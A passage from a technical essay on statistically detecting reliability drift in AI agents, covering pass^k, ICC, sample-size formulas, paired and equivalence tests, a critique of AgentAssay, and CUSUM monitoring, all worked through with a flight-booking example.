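| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise in ICC on Level 3, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, as a large gain in consistency. That is questionable, because GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's. The ICC still rose because the differences between questions increased even more. GPT-4o failed almost all of the questions, while GPT-5 could reliably answer some of them. The ICC thus depends on the mix of questions as well as on the agent.

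They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, but their own FRAMES results are a counterexample. GPT-5 had the lowest ICC of the eight systems they tested there, yet it was more likely than GPT-4o with search to answer a question correctly twice in a row, which is what most users would care about. Its pass^2 works out at 68%, against 57% for GPT-4o with search.

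The number of trials they recommend (8 to 16 for Levels 1 and 2, about 32 for Level 3) may be higher than necessary. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimated ICC fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Much of this decline seems to come from bias in their formula. They calculate the between-question variance from the spread of the question averages, but random noise in an average of T runs inflates that variance by the within-question variance divided by T. Given the 64-trial result, this noise alone would raise the ICC to about 0.48 with two trials and 0.35 with eight. Calculating the ICC from unbiased estimates of pass^1 and pass^2 removes most of this bias, though an estimate from two trials would still be imprecise.

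### Does pass^k detect drift better?

The calculations below suggest that pass^k is better than pass@1 at detecting only some kinds of drift, even though it can fall much further. They follow from the definitions of the two metrics and are not a published finding.

Suppose first that all 50 booking tasks are equally hard. When the true pass rate p falls from 80% to 70%, pass^4 falls from 0.41 to 0.24, a drop of 17 points instead of ten. But the standard error grows too, because a small error in the estimate of p becomes an error about 4p³ times as large in p⁴. That factor is 2.0 at a pass rate of 80% and 1.4 at 70%. With many runs per task, the before-and-after difference and its standard error are both 1.7 times as large for pass^4 as for pass@1, so the two metrics provide about the same evidence of a change.

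With few runs, pass^4 is worse than pass@1 at detecting a change. If the operator runs every task four times before the change and four times after it, pass@1 is expected to fall by 2.3 standard errors and pass^4 by only 1.8. This is because pass^4 then depends only on whether all four runs of a task passed, so three passes count the same as none. When tasks are equally hard, the total number of passes contains all the information in the data about p.

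If tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k gives more weight to declines in tasks that used to pass reliably. When a task's pass rate falls from 95% to 85%, its p⁴ drops by 0.29, but a fall from 50% to 40% lowers p⁴ by only 0.04. Suppose 40 of the booking tasks have a pass rate of 95% and the other ten a pass rate of 20%, for an average of 80%. The format change then lowers each of the 40 easy tasks to 82.5%, so the average falls to 70%. With four runs per task before and after, the fall is 3.0 standard errors in pass@1 and 3.5 in pass^4. Pass^4 is the better signal here because the ten hard tasks, which have not changed, add noise to pass@1 but barely affect pass^4.

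If the change affected only the ten hard tasks and made them fail every time, pass@1 would drop from 80% to 76%, but pass^4 would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. An operator should therefore use pass^k as an alarm alongside pass@1, and choose k in advance, because trying several values afterwards and reporting the one with the largest change would increase the risk of a false alarm.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide some relevant data, although they were not studying drift over time. They made cosmetic changes to the desktop environment that did not affect how the tasks worked, then compared three runs in the original environment with a set of one original run and two runs in altered environments. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^1 fell from 70.2% to 67.5% and pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

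Two tests were applied to these differences, and both compare each task with itself. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that started or stopped passing all three runs, so it tracks changes in pass^3. If b tasks started and c stopped, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the change in each task's number of passes, so it is closer to a test of pass^1. Claude's pass^3 had fallen twice as far as its pass^1, but both tests gave the same result, a significant change for Claude and no significant change for the other two models.

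In another experiment, where the researchers rewrote ambiguous instructions, the two tests gave different results. Claude's improvement was significant only under McNemar's test, and Kimi's only under the Wilcoxon test. This fits the derivation, since Claude already passed 61% of tasks in all three runs and Kimi only 36%, but two cases are not much evidence.

### When pass^k misleads

An evaluator needs at least k runs of each task to estimate pass^k without bias. The booking operator runs each task once a day, so one day of runs is not enough to estimate even pass^2.

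Pass^k is also hard to estimate precisely when k is high. Suppose all 50 tasks have a pass rate of 90% and the operator runs each ten times. The standard error is 1.3 points for pass@1 and 6.7 for pass^10, because the ten runs of each task count as a single pass or fail for pass^10. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact variances for the unbiased estimators of pass@k and pass^k, so evaluators can report a margin of error for either.

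The formulas assume that runs are independent, and a day effect breaks this assumption. For example, if an agent passes a task 95% of the time on good days and 65% on bad days, and the two are equally common, its average pass rate is 80%. Four runs on four different days will all pass about 41% of the time, but four runs on the same day will all pass about 50% of the time, because they share that day's conditions. An operator who does all the repeats in one afternoon may therefore overestimate how reliable the agent will be over a month.

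Spreading the runs over a longer period creates a different problem, because the agent may drift in the meantime. Suppose five booking tasks passed every day until the flight-search service changed its format and have failed every day since. If the operator pools two weeks of runs from before the change with two weeks from after it, each task has a pass rate of 50% and appears as unstable as a task can be, even though its results never varied within either period. The operator would mistake drift for run-to-run variance, but could avoid this by checking the order of the results before calculating any of these measures.

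### Measures beyond pass and fail

In pass^k, a failed booking run counts as 0 whether it timed out without changing anything or charged the customer for the wrong flight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to capture more of what happens. They cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

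One study tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors. For the consistency measures, each model ran each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is a task's observed pass rate. This equals 1 minus four times the observed within-task variance, so it contains essentially the same information as pass^1 − pass^2. With only five runs, the measure tends to be too high. An agent that passes every task 60% of the time has a true value of 0.04, but five runs per task would give 0.23 on average. The measure also gives a full score of 1 to an agent that fails everything. Rabanser and colleagues found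 that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that weaker models fail the same tasks every time.

Unlike pass^k, the measures of trajectory and resource consistency compare which actions an agent takes in repeated runs, in what order, and how much time and money it uses. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in varying order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. For the booking operator, such records might show a change that the pass rate does not. For example, after the new fare format appears, the agent might make two extra searches per booking and still choose the right flight.

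Rabanser and colleagues also measure environment robustness directly. They rename parameters, reorder fields and change date formats, then divide the accuracy after these changes by the accuracy before, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. Most models scored close to 1, though the researchers note that agents meet other kinds of changes in practice. The booking agent would score 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Because of the cap, random noise can only lower the score. If the operator ran the 50 tasks once before and once after a change that had no effect, the score would average about 0.96 rather than 1.

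Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also score each run as pass or fail, but they vary the conditions to find the causes of inconsistency. When they made GPT-5's task instructions more explicit, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some apparent randomness in an agent may therefore come from ambiguous tasks for which the grader accepts only one reading. In the booking suite, "book a morning flight" could be such a task if the grader accepts only departures before ten o'clock.

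Partial credit also helps distinguish between failures. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six weighted subtasks. In one programming task, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause of a slow database query, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, and 0.20 each for keeping the data intact and passing the tests. Across ten open-weight models, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest. Booking tasks could have similar checkpoints, such as finding the right flight, calculating the full fare and making the reservation. If scores for the fare calculation fell while those for the flight search stayed the same, the operator would know to examine how the agent calculates fares.

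## How many runs a before-and-after comparison needs

Suppose the flight-search company announces that its new response format will take effect on 1 June, so the booking operator knows which runs to compare. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how small a fall the operator wants to detect.

### The two-proportion formula

Let p₁ be the true pass rate before the change and p₂ the true pass rate after it. If every run uses a freshly drawn task, so that all runs are independent, the operator needs

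n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs on each side. The square bracket is the variance of one run before the change plus that of one run after it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level. At the 5% level, the two scores must differ by at least 1.96 standard errors before the operator concludes that anything has changed. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. It has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to have 80% power.

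For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 runs on each side. The table shows how the number grows as the change shrinks.

| Fall in pass rate | Runs on each side | Days at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 2 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 | 6 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,091 | 22 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,507 | 131 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,580 | 512 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. To detect a one-point fall, the operator would need 17 months of data on each side of the comparison, and something else would almost certainly change in that time.

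Detecting a ten-point fall with 90% power takes 389 runs instead of 291. If the operator decides in advance to test only for falls, 1.64 replaces 1.96 and the number of runs drops from 291 to 229. Detecting a fall from 98% to 88% takes only about 100 runs, because outcomes vary less when the pass rate is close to 100%.

### What the operator gains by keeping the same tasks

Because the booking operator runs the same 50 tasks every day, differences in difficulty cancel out of the comparison and only within-task variance, pass^1 − pass^2, remains. If the operator runs each of N tasks once, the standard deviation of the score is at least

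noise floor = √((pass^1 − pass^2)/N).

This figure is a floor because any other day-to-day variation adds to it. The floor is 3.2 points for the booking agent, which has a pass^1 of 0.80 and a pass^2 of 0.75. The operator can estimate pass^2 without extra runs by taking pairs of days from a stable period and counting the tasks that passed on both days.

To find the number of runs for a fixed suite, the operator puts the two within-task variances into the square bracket of the formula. If both are 0.05, detecting a ten-point fall takes 79 runs on each side instead of 291. The reduction may be smaller, because drift often makes reliable tasks unreliable. Suppose again that 40 tasks fall from a 95% pass rate to 82.5% while ten hard tasks stay at 20%. Within-task variance then rises from 0.07 to about 0.15, and the comparison takes 171 runs on each side.

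This gain disappears if the operator pools all runs and treats them as independent coin tosses. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. The pooled confidence interval was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for a model's performance on these 99 problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for its performance on new problems of the same kind.

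### Checking the noise floor against published spreads

The ten repeats of SWE-bench Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues allow a check of the formula on real agents. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness had a pass^1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for pass rates that differ between tasks) to these figures gives a within-task variance of 0.085 to 0.10. For 500 tasks, the formula then predicts a noise floor of 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points across the ten scores.

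For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the three figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The same method gives a floor of 1.1 to 1.2 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.1 points. So run-to-run variance within tasks seems to explain nearly all of the spread in these two cases, although a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is uncertain by about a quarter.

In the online-shop test by Hajimiri and colleagues, the floor is 1.8 points, but the observed spread was only 0.9. If the runs are independent, a spread below the floor must be due to chance, which would not be surprising with three repeats.

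### Repeating a whole benchmark

An evaluator who already knows the standard deviation σ of a suite's score can work with whole runs of the suite. To detect a change of Δ points with 80% power at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs of the suite on each side. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated this for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments. The first three columns of numbers below are theirs. The last applies the formula to a suite of 50 similar tasks, where the median standard deviation of 1.5 points becomes 4.7.

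| Change to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 | 50 tasks, σ = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 354 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 89 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Nine runs of a 500-task suite require 4,500 task runs per agent. Many papers report progress from a single run of each agent, but a two-point gain measured that way is weak evidence of an improvement. A single run before and after is enough to detect a ten-point fall on 500 tasks, provided the evaluator already knows σ from earlier repeats. The booking operator, with 50 tasks, would need about four days before the change and four after if its agent were as variable as these coding agents.

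### The same tasks or flight bookings in general

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. His formula is for comparing two models, but the two can equally be one agent before and after a change. With K runs of each task on each side, the number of tasks needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

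Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the within-task variances before and after, δ is the average change the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the variance of the true change from task to task. ω² is zero if every task becomes ten points less reliable, and positive if some tasks break while others are unaffected. Repeating each task more times does not reduce ω².

Suppose five booking tasks that always passed now always fail, and the other 45 give the same result as before. The pass rate on these 50 tasks has fallen by exactly ten points, with no uncertainty. But 50 tasks are a small sample, so the 95% interval for the agent's decline at booking flights in general runs from about 2 to 18 points. The drop on the 50 tasks is usually enough to detect drift. The general decline matters when the operator has to estimate how many customers the change will affect.

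In Miller's example, the pass rates of two models have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. He sets ω² at 1/9, finds that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and so suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests. The 1/9 seems to be an arithmetic mistake, because his formula for paired differences gives ω² = 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. Detecting small differences in general skill still takes many questions.

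Zhou and colleagues measured how much repeated runs can help with this more general question. The variance of a score can shrink at most by a factor of

1 + (within-task variance)/(between-task variance),

which is the same as 1/ICC. Across the 14 models they included in their summary, the median of this ceiling was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Even an unlimited number of repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the one that gained most. The reason is that about 80% of the problems either passed all five times or failed all five times, so repeating them added little information.

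The ceiling could be higher for agents, because Zhou and colleagues asked for one program per problem, without tools, and set the temperature to 0.3 for most models. The ICC of 0.304 that Mustahsan and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions would give a ceiling of 3.3. More importantly for drift, the ceiling does not apply to a comparison on a fixed suite. The only noise there is within-task variance, so 50 tasks run twice give the same precision as 100 similar tasks run once.

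### Paired tests

Paired tests remove the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. McNemar's test is the simplest when each task is run once before and once after. Suppose nine booking tasks passed on 31 May and failed on 1 June, while four did the opposite. The statistic is (9 − 4)²/(9 + 4) = 1.9, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Whether a net change is significant depends on both its size and the total number of tasks that changed status. In the altered desktop environments of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant net loss of 20 reliably solved tasks, while GPT-5's net loss of ten was not significant. A net loss of ten is significant only if no more than 26 tasks changed status, whereas a net loss of 20 is significant with up to 104.

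When each task has several runs before and after, McNemar's test wastes information because it reduces each task's runs on each side to a single yes or no. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test keeps more of that information. It calculates the change in each task's number of passes, leaves out tasks with no change, ranks the remaining changes by size, and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises.

A permutation test makes fewer assumptions and tests the average pass rate directly. Suppose the operator has six runs of each task from before 1 June and six from after. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so a computer can shuffle them among the 12 runs of each task and recalculate the difference in pass rate. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. A task that passed all 12 times adds nothing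 to the difference in any shuffle.

Shuffling within tasks is valid only if runs from the same day are independent of each other. If there are day effects, all 50 results from a day have to move together, which leaves far fewer possible shuffles. Three days before and three after can be relabelled in only 20 ways, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 10%. With four days on each side there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

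These methods are well established. Every routine in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of language models, is decades old.

### When more runs stop helping

If w is the within-task variance, n the number of runs in a day and σ_d the standard deviation of the day effect, the variance of a day's score is

w/n + σ_d².

More runs on the same day reduce only the first term. The table shows how many days the booking operator needs on each side if w is 0.05 and day effects have a standard deviation of 3 points.

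| Runs per day | Standard deviation of a day's score | Days for a 10-point fall | Days for a 5-point fall | Days for a 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 points | 3 | 12 | 75 |
| 100 | 3.7 points | 3 | 9 | 55 |
| 500 | 3.2 points | 2 | 7 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 2 | 6 | 36 |

With ten times as many runs a day, the operator can detect a five-point fall in seven days instead of 12, but needs 3,500 runs on each side instead of 600. The table's figures hold if the operator already knows the spread of daily scores from a long stable period. Without that history, two or three days on each side are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

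A long history of results from before the change also reduces the number of days of testing needed after it. If the operator has 30 days of results from before 1 June, detecting a five-point fall at 50 runs a day takes eight days after the change instead of 12. This is a good reason to start daily tests well before any change is due.

Ignoring day effects can be worse than having too few runs. An operator might do 500 runs on the afternoon before an update and 500 on the afternoon after, then apply a test that allows only for within-task variance. The test would give a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference, when the true figure is 4.5. Even if the update changed nothing, the operator would find a "significant" difference more than half the time.

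The operator can use the noise floor to check for day effects. Without day effects, the booking agent's daily scores over 30 days in which nothing changed should have a standard deviation close to the floor of 3.2 points, and chance would push it above 3.9 only 5% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4.4, the excess variance is 4.4² − 3.2² ≈ 9, so the day effects have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A slow drift during the 30 days would also raise the standard deviation, so the operator should first plot the scores in date order to look for one.

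Zhou and colleagues note that changes in how a provider serves a model would break their assumption of independent runs, but they could not check for such changes because they did not know when the provider had processed each request. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models on harmful advice and measured how often their answers stayed acceptable. The same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and Kaplan warns against treating differences of that size as drift when the scores being compared came from different instances. Some of this variation may be ordinary noise, because two samples from an unchanged model also typically differed by about 3 points.

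### AgentAssay's attempt to reduce the number of runs

Hundreds of runs per comparison can be expensive. Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay to reduce this cost and reports savings of 78% to 100%, based on a $227 evaluation with 7,605 runs, five models and three types of task. The evidence comes from a single-author technical report from March 2026, and several of its claims are weak.

AgentAssay compares new runs with a baseline to test whether an agent has got worse. The verdict is "fail" if the observed drop in performance is statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest drop that matters to the user. It is "pass" if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of δ. Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

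Requiring a minimum observed fall of δ prevents alarms over trivial changes, but it also limits the test's power. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time. The test then has at most about 50% power however many runs the user makes, although under Bhardwaj's theorem it should reach whatever power the user has chosen. A user who wants to detect a ten-point fall should therefore set δ well below ten points.

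Bhardwaj says that detecting a ten-point change with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. His formula gives that number only if the pass rate is about 95%. It gives 190 runs at 90% and 337 at 80%. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the standard two-sided formula gives 389 runs on each side of the comparison, and his one-sided version gives 317. With 100 runs on each side, an ordinary one-sided test would detect the booking agent's decline about half the time. The figure of 100 is roughly right for the easier problem of testing one set of runs against a known pass rate of 90%.

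#### Stopping early

Part of the claimed saving comes from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the booking operator wants to distinguish a pass rate of 80% from one of 70%. Each pass adds ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 to a running total, and each failure adds ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the operator concludes that the rate has fallen if the total rises to 2.77, or that it hasn't if the total drops to −1.56. By Wald's approximation, this takes 52 runs on average if the agent is unchanged and 68 if it has declined, compared with about 110 for a fixed-size test.

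The test does reduce the number of runs needed, but it assumes that the operator knows the old pass rate and that every run has the same chance of success. Several hard tasks at the start could trigger a false alarm, so the operator should shuffle the task order. The test may also finish within a day or two, before day-to-day effects average out.

Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, with no variation between repetitions. This is a best case because every agent in that comparison passed every run, so the test's running total fell by the same amount each time and reached the lower limit after the same number of runs. The test would need more runs for an agent that sometimes fails. One of his worked examples also seems too optimistic, since it gives an average of 34 runs to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, while his formula gives about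 54.

#### Comparing what agents do

A pass or fail is only a small part of the information in a run. AgentAssay also converts the record of each run into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it met errors and what the run cost. To compare the average fingerprints before and after a change, it uses Hotelling's T-squared test:

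T² = [n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × (f₁ − f₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f₁ − f₂)

The vectors f₁ and f₂ are the two average fingerprints, and S is the matrix of variances and covariances within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to features that vary a lot from run to run and avoids counting the same change twice when two features rise and fall together. With a single feature, T² is the square of the ordinary t statistic.

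Such a test can need far fewer runs than a comparison of pass rates. If the booking agent normally makes four searches per booking with a standard deviation of one, and the new format raises the average to five, about 16 runs on each side are enough to detect the difference. However, the operator would know only that the agent behaves differently, and an extra search might be a sensible response to the new format.

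In Bhardwaj's evaluation, fingerprints detected behavioural changes in 86% of comparisons, while tests of the pass rate detected none. No pass rate changed, so the evaluation doesn't show how well pass-rate tests detect changes. The 86% is also hard to interpret, because Bhardwaj had not yet run the experiments in which he deliberately makes an agent worse. Without a known change, some or all of these detections could be false alarms.

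The claimed saving of 100% comes from reusing recorded runs. That works for checks such as whether the agent ever used a forbidden tool. But runs recorded in May cannot show how the agent handles a format introduced in June, and Bhardwaj notes that testing for a regression requires new runs of the changed version. An operator could avoid paying for extra runs by analysing customers' bookings from June, though customers in June may ask for different trips than customers in May did.

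### Showing that nothing changed

Suppose the booking agent scores 80% on 31 May and 74% on 1 June. Based on within-task variance alone, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of ten points as well as with no fall, so the operator cannot conclude that the new format is harmless. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, even when there is a large one.

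To support a claim of no change, the operator needs an equivalence test, which, unlike the usual test, starts by assuming that the pass rate has changed by at least some margin. The operator chooses the margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 5 points or more and one to rule out a rise of that size. If both succeed at the 5% level, the operator can conclude that the change is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5 points.

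An equivalence test with a tight margin needs many runs. If nothing has changed and there are no day effects, the booking operator needs about 343 runs on each side for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. With day effects of 3 points and 50 runs a day, the operator needs about two weeks of runs on each side. The margin should reflect how large a fall the operator would tolerate. If the operator chose it after seeing the results, almost any data could pass the test.

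When Kaplan finds no drift, he reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. He also reports the size of change each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With the same 30 sets of questions, this minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time, but 6.5 to 11 points for models at 85% and 63%.

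He checked his procedure with a null test, in which he sampled every version of each model twice and compared the two samples. Since both came from the same version, any significant difference was a false alarm. On one set of questions, this happened in 2 of 40 comparisons, the 5% that the method should produce. The booking operator could do the same by splitting a stable month in half, although a single comparison would provide little information about the false-alarm rate.

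Even a precise finding of no change applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it scored 1.2 points below the same model trained on correct advice (95% interval for the difference, −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning switched off, the gap on the same questions was 30 points.

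## Finding a change of unknown date in agent logs

Suppose the flight-search company changes its response format without telling anyone. The booking operator doesn't know when the change happened, so they can't split the runs into "before" and "after". Instead, they have to check new results each day and decide whether the agent's behavior has changed.

Testing each day's score against the usual 80% at the 5% level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. The chance of at least one in 30 days is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Over a year, the operator would investigate about 18 false alarms.

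The same problem arises when an operator looks back over the whole log for the date that best separates good scores from bad ones. If the operator tries every date except those near the two ends, the largest difference must be about 3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

Change-point methods account for this repeated checking. An operator can judge them by the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed and by the average delay in detecting a real change. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both. (Statisticians call the time to a false alarm the "average run length", where "run" means a stretch of observations rather than an attempt at a task.) In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (June 2026), a position paper without experiments, Xie argues that operators should reduce each interaction to a score and apply a change-point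 method to the series of scores. How well this works depends heavily on the choice of score.

### Which series to watch

Besides passes and failures, agent logs may include the inputs and results of tool calls, response times, token counts and costs, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies. The table shows how the new fare format would probably affect some of these series, and what else could affect them.

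| Series | Likely response to the new fare format | Other events that move it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and values in tool results | Changes with the first reply | Seasonal prices, a new optional field |
| Tool error codes | None, because the service still reports success | Short outages, rate limits |
| Retries | None, unless the agent notices a problem | Slow networks, rate limits |
| Tool-call frequencies | May rise if the agent searches again to check a fare | Harder tasks |
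| Steps per run | May rise with the extra searches | Harder tasks |
| Tokens per run | Rises slightly, because each reply is longer | Wordier replies from any tool |
| Refusals | Probably none | A few unusual requests |
| Pass or fail | Falls by ten points, which takes days to confirm | Harder tasks, a new grader |

If the company had instead retired the old endpoint, the table would show error codes and retries jumping within minutes.

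Tool results usually change first because they don't depend on how the agent copes with the change. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a working system at Amazon, where an agent diagnoses warehouse alarms. The agent used to write new code for every data query, but now calls fixed tools that return the same value for the same input. One data service silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A second agent, which reviews the tools' logs in batches, noticed that the distribution of values had shifted. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that run-to-run variation in freshly written code can hide such changes. In another case, a field's type differed between the test and production systems. Generated code had silently adapted to the difference, while the fixed tool raised an error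 every time.

The booking operator could do something similar by logging the raw reply to one fixed search each day. But an alarm on this series only shows that the service has changed, and the agent may handle the new format well.

Automatic checks on tool results can also produce many false alarms. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a check that looked only at the structure of results had a false-positive rate of 18% on clean runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs for a check on the shapes each tool can return. The two checks were used on different tools and defined an acceptable reply differently, so operators can't assume either rate will apply to their own agent.

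Counts of steps and calls have the opposite weakness, since they may not change when the content is wrong. Dubey's main monitor tracks the text, token probabilities and actions at each step. Across nine sets of runs with injected faults, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, where the agent repeats itself, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. A booking agent that compares base fares instead of full fares makes the usual number of calls and looks normal by most of these measures.

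The consistency or fluency of an agent's answers can mislead when nobody can check whether the answers are right. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 100-turn conversations in which they had to track budgets or stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. Consistency and logical coherence fell far less, and the similarity between repeated answers rose. The models had settled on wrong answers, so a monitor based on similarity would have shown an improvement.

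For a fixed test suite, the main series to monitor should be pass/fail results, with tool results as an early warning. The other series are more useful for working out what went wrong after an alarm.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM, or cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that the pass rate has fallen. E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it uses the same scores as Wald's sequential test:

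pass: ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134

failure: ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.405

The score for a failure is positive because failures are more likely at 70% than at 80%. It is about three times as large as the score for a pass because failures are rarer. After each run, the operator updates the total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score)

The "max" resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Wald's test has no reset because it stops once the evidence for an unchanged agent is strong enough, but a monitor has to keep running. An average day at 80% has 40 passes and 10 failures and adds −1.29, so without the reset the total would be about −39 after 30 ordinary days. An average day at 70% adds only +1.41, so the total would take about 27 days after the change to return to zero.

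The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. In this example, h = ln 1000 = 6.91, the format changes on 1 June, and the operator updates the total once a day.

| Day | Passes out of 50 | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 40 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 1 June | 36 | +0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 June | 33 | +2.49 | 3.36 |
| 3 June | 37 | +0.33 | 3.69 |
| 4 June | 34 | +1.95 | 5.63 |
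| 5 June | 35 | +1.41 | 7.04 |

The alarm comes on 5 June, although no single day was bad enough to stand out. The total was last at zero on 31 May, so the operator's best estimate is that the change happened on 1 June.

#### False alarms and delay

With h = ln 1000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 runs, or 20 days at 50 runs a day. After the change, the average score per run is 0.7 × (−0.134) + 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.0282, so the total takes roughly 6.91/0.0282 = 245 runs to reach the threshold, or about five days. To guarantee no more than one false alarm a year, the operator needs h = ln 18,250 = 9.81, which raises the delay to about 350 runs, or seven days.

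These figures are approximations. They assume that runs are independent, that all tasks are equally hard, and that the pass rate fell from exactly 80% to exactly 70%. The delay of 245 runs is also slightly too long because it ignores the resets to zero. Accounting for the resets gives about 220 runs.

The guarantee is very cautious. If the assumptions hold, the average time to a false alarm with h = ln 1000 is more than 40,000 runs, or over two years of daily testing. An operator who trusts the assumptions can therefore use a lower threshold. With h of about 6, false alarms occur about once a year, and the delay is about 185 runs (just under four days) instead of 350.

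The rule of raising an alarm at 31 passes or fewer also gives about one false alarm a year, but takes seven days on average to detect the fall to 70%. CUSUM's advantage is larger for smaller changes. For a fall to 75%, the rule takes about a month, while a CUSUM designed for a fall of that size takes about 11 days.

CUSUM is less effective if the actual change is much smaller than the one it was designed to detect. If it was designed for a fall from 80% to 70% but the pass rate falls only to 75%, the scores average almost zero, so the total reaches the threshold of 6.91 only by chance, after about 900 runs. CUSUM still works well for larger falls, and detects a fall to 60% after about 85 runs.

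### EWMA charts, segmentation and e-detectors

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is simpler to explain to colleagues. Each day the operator calculates

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

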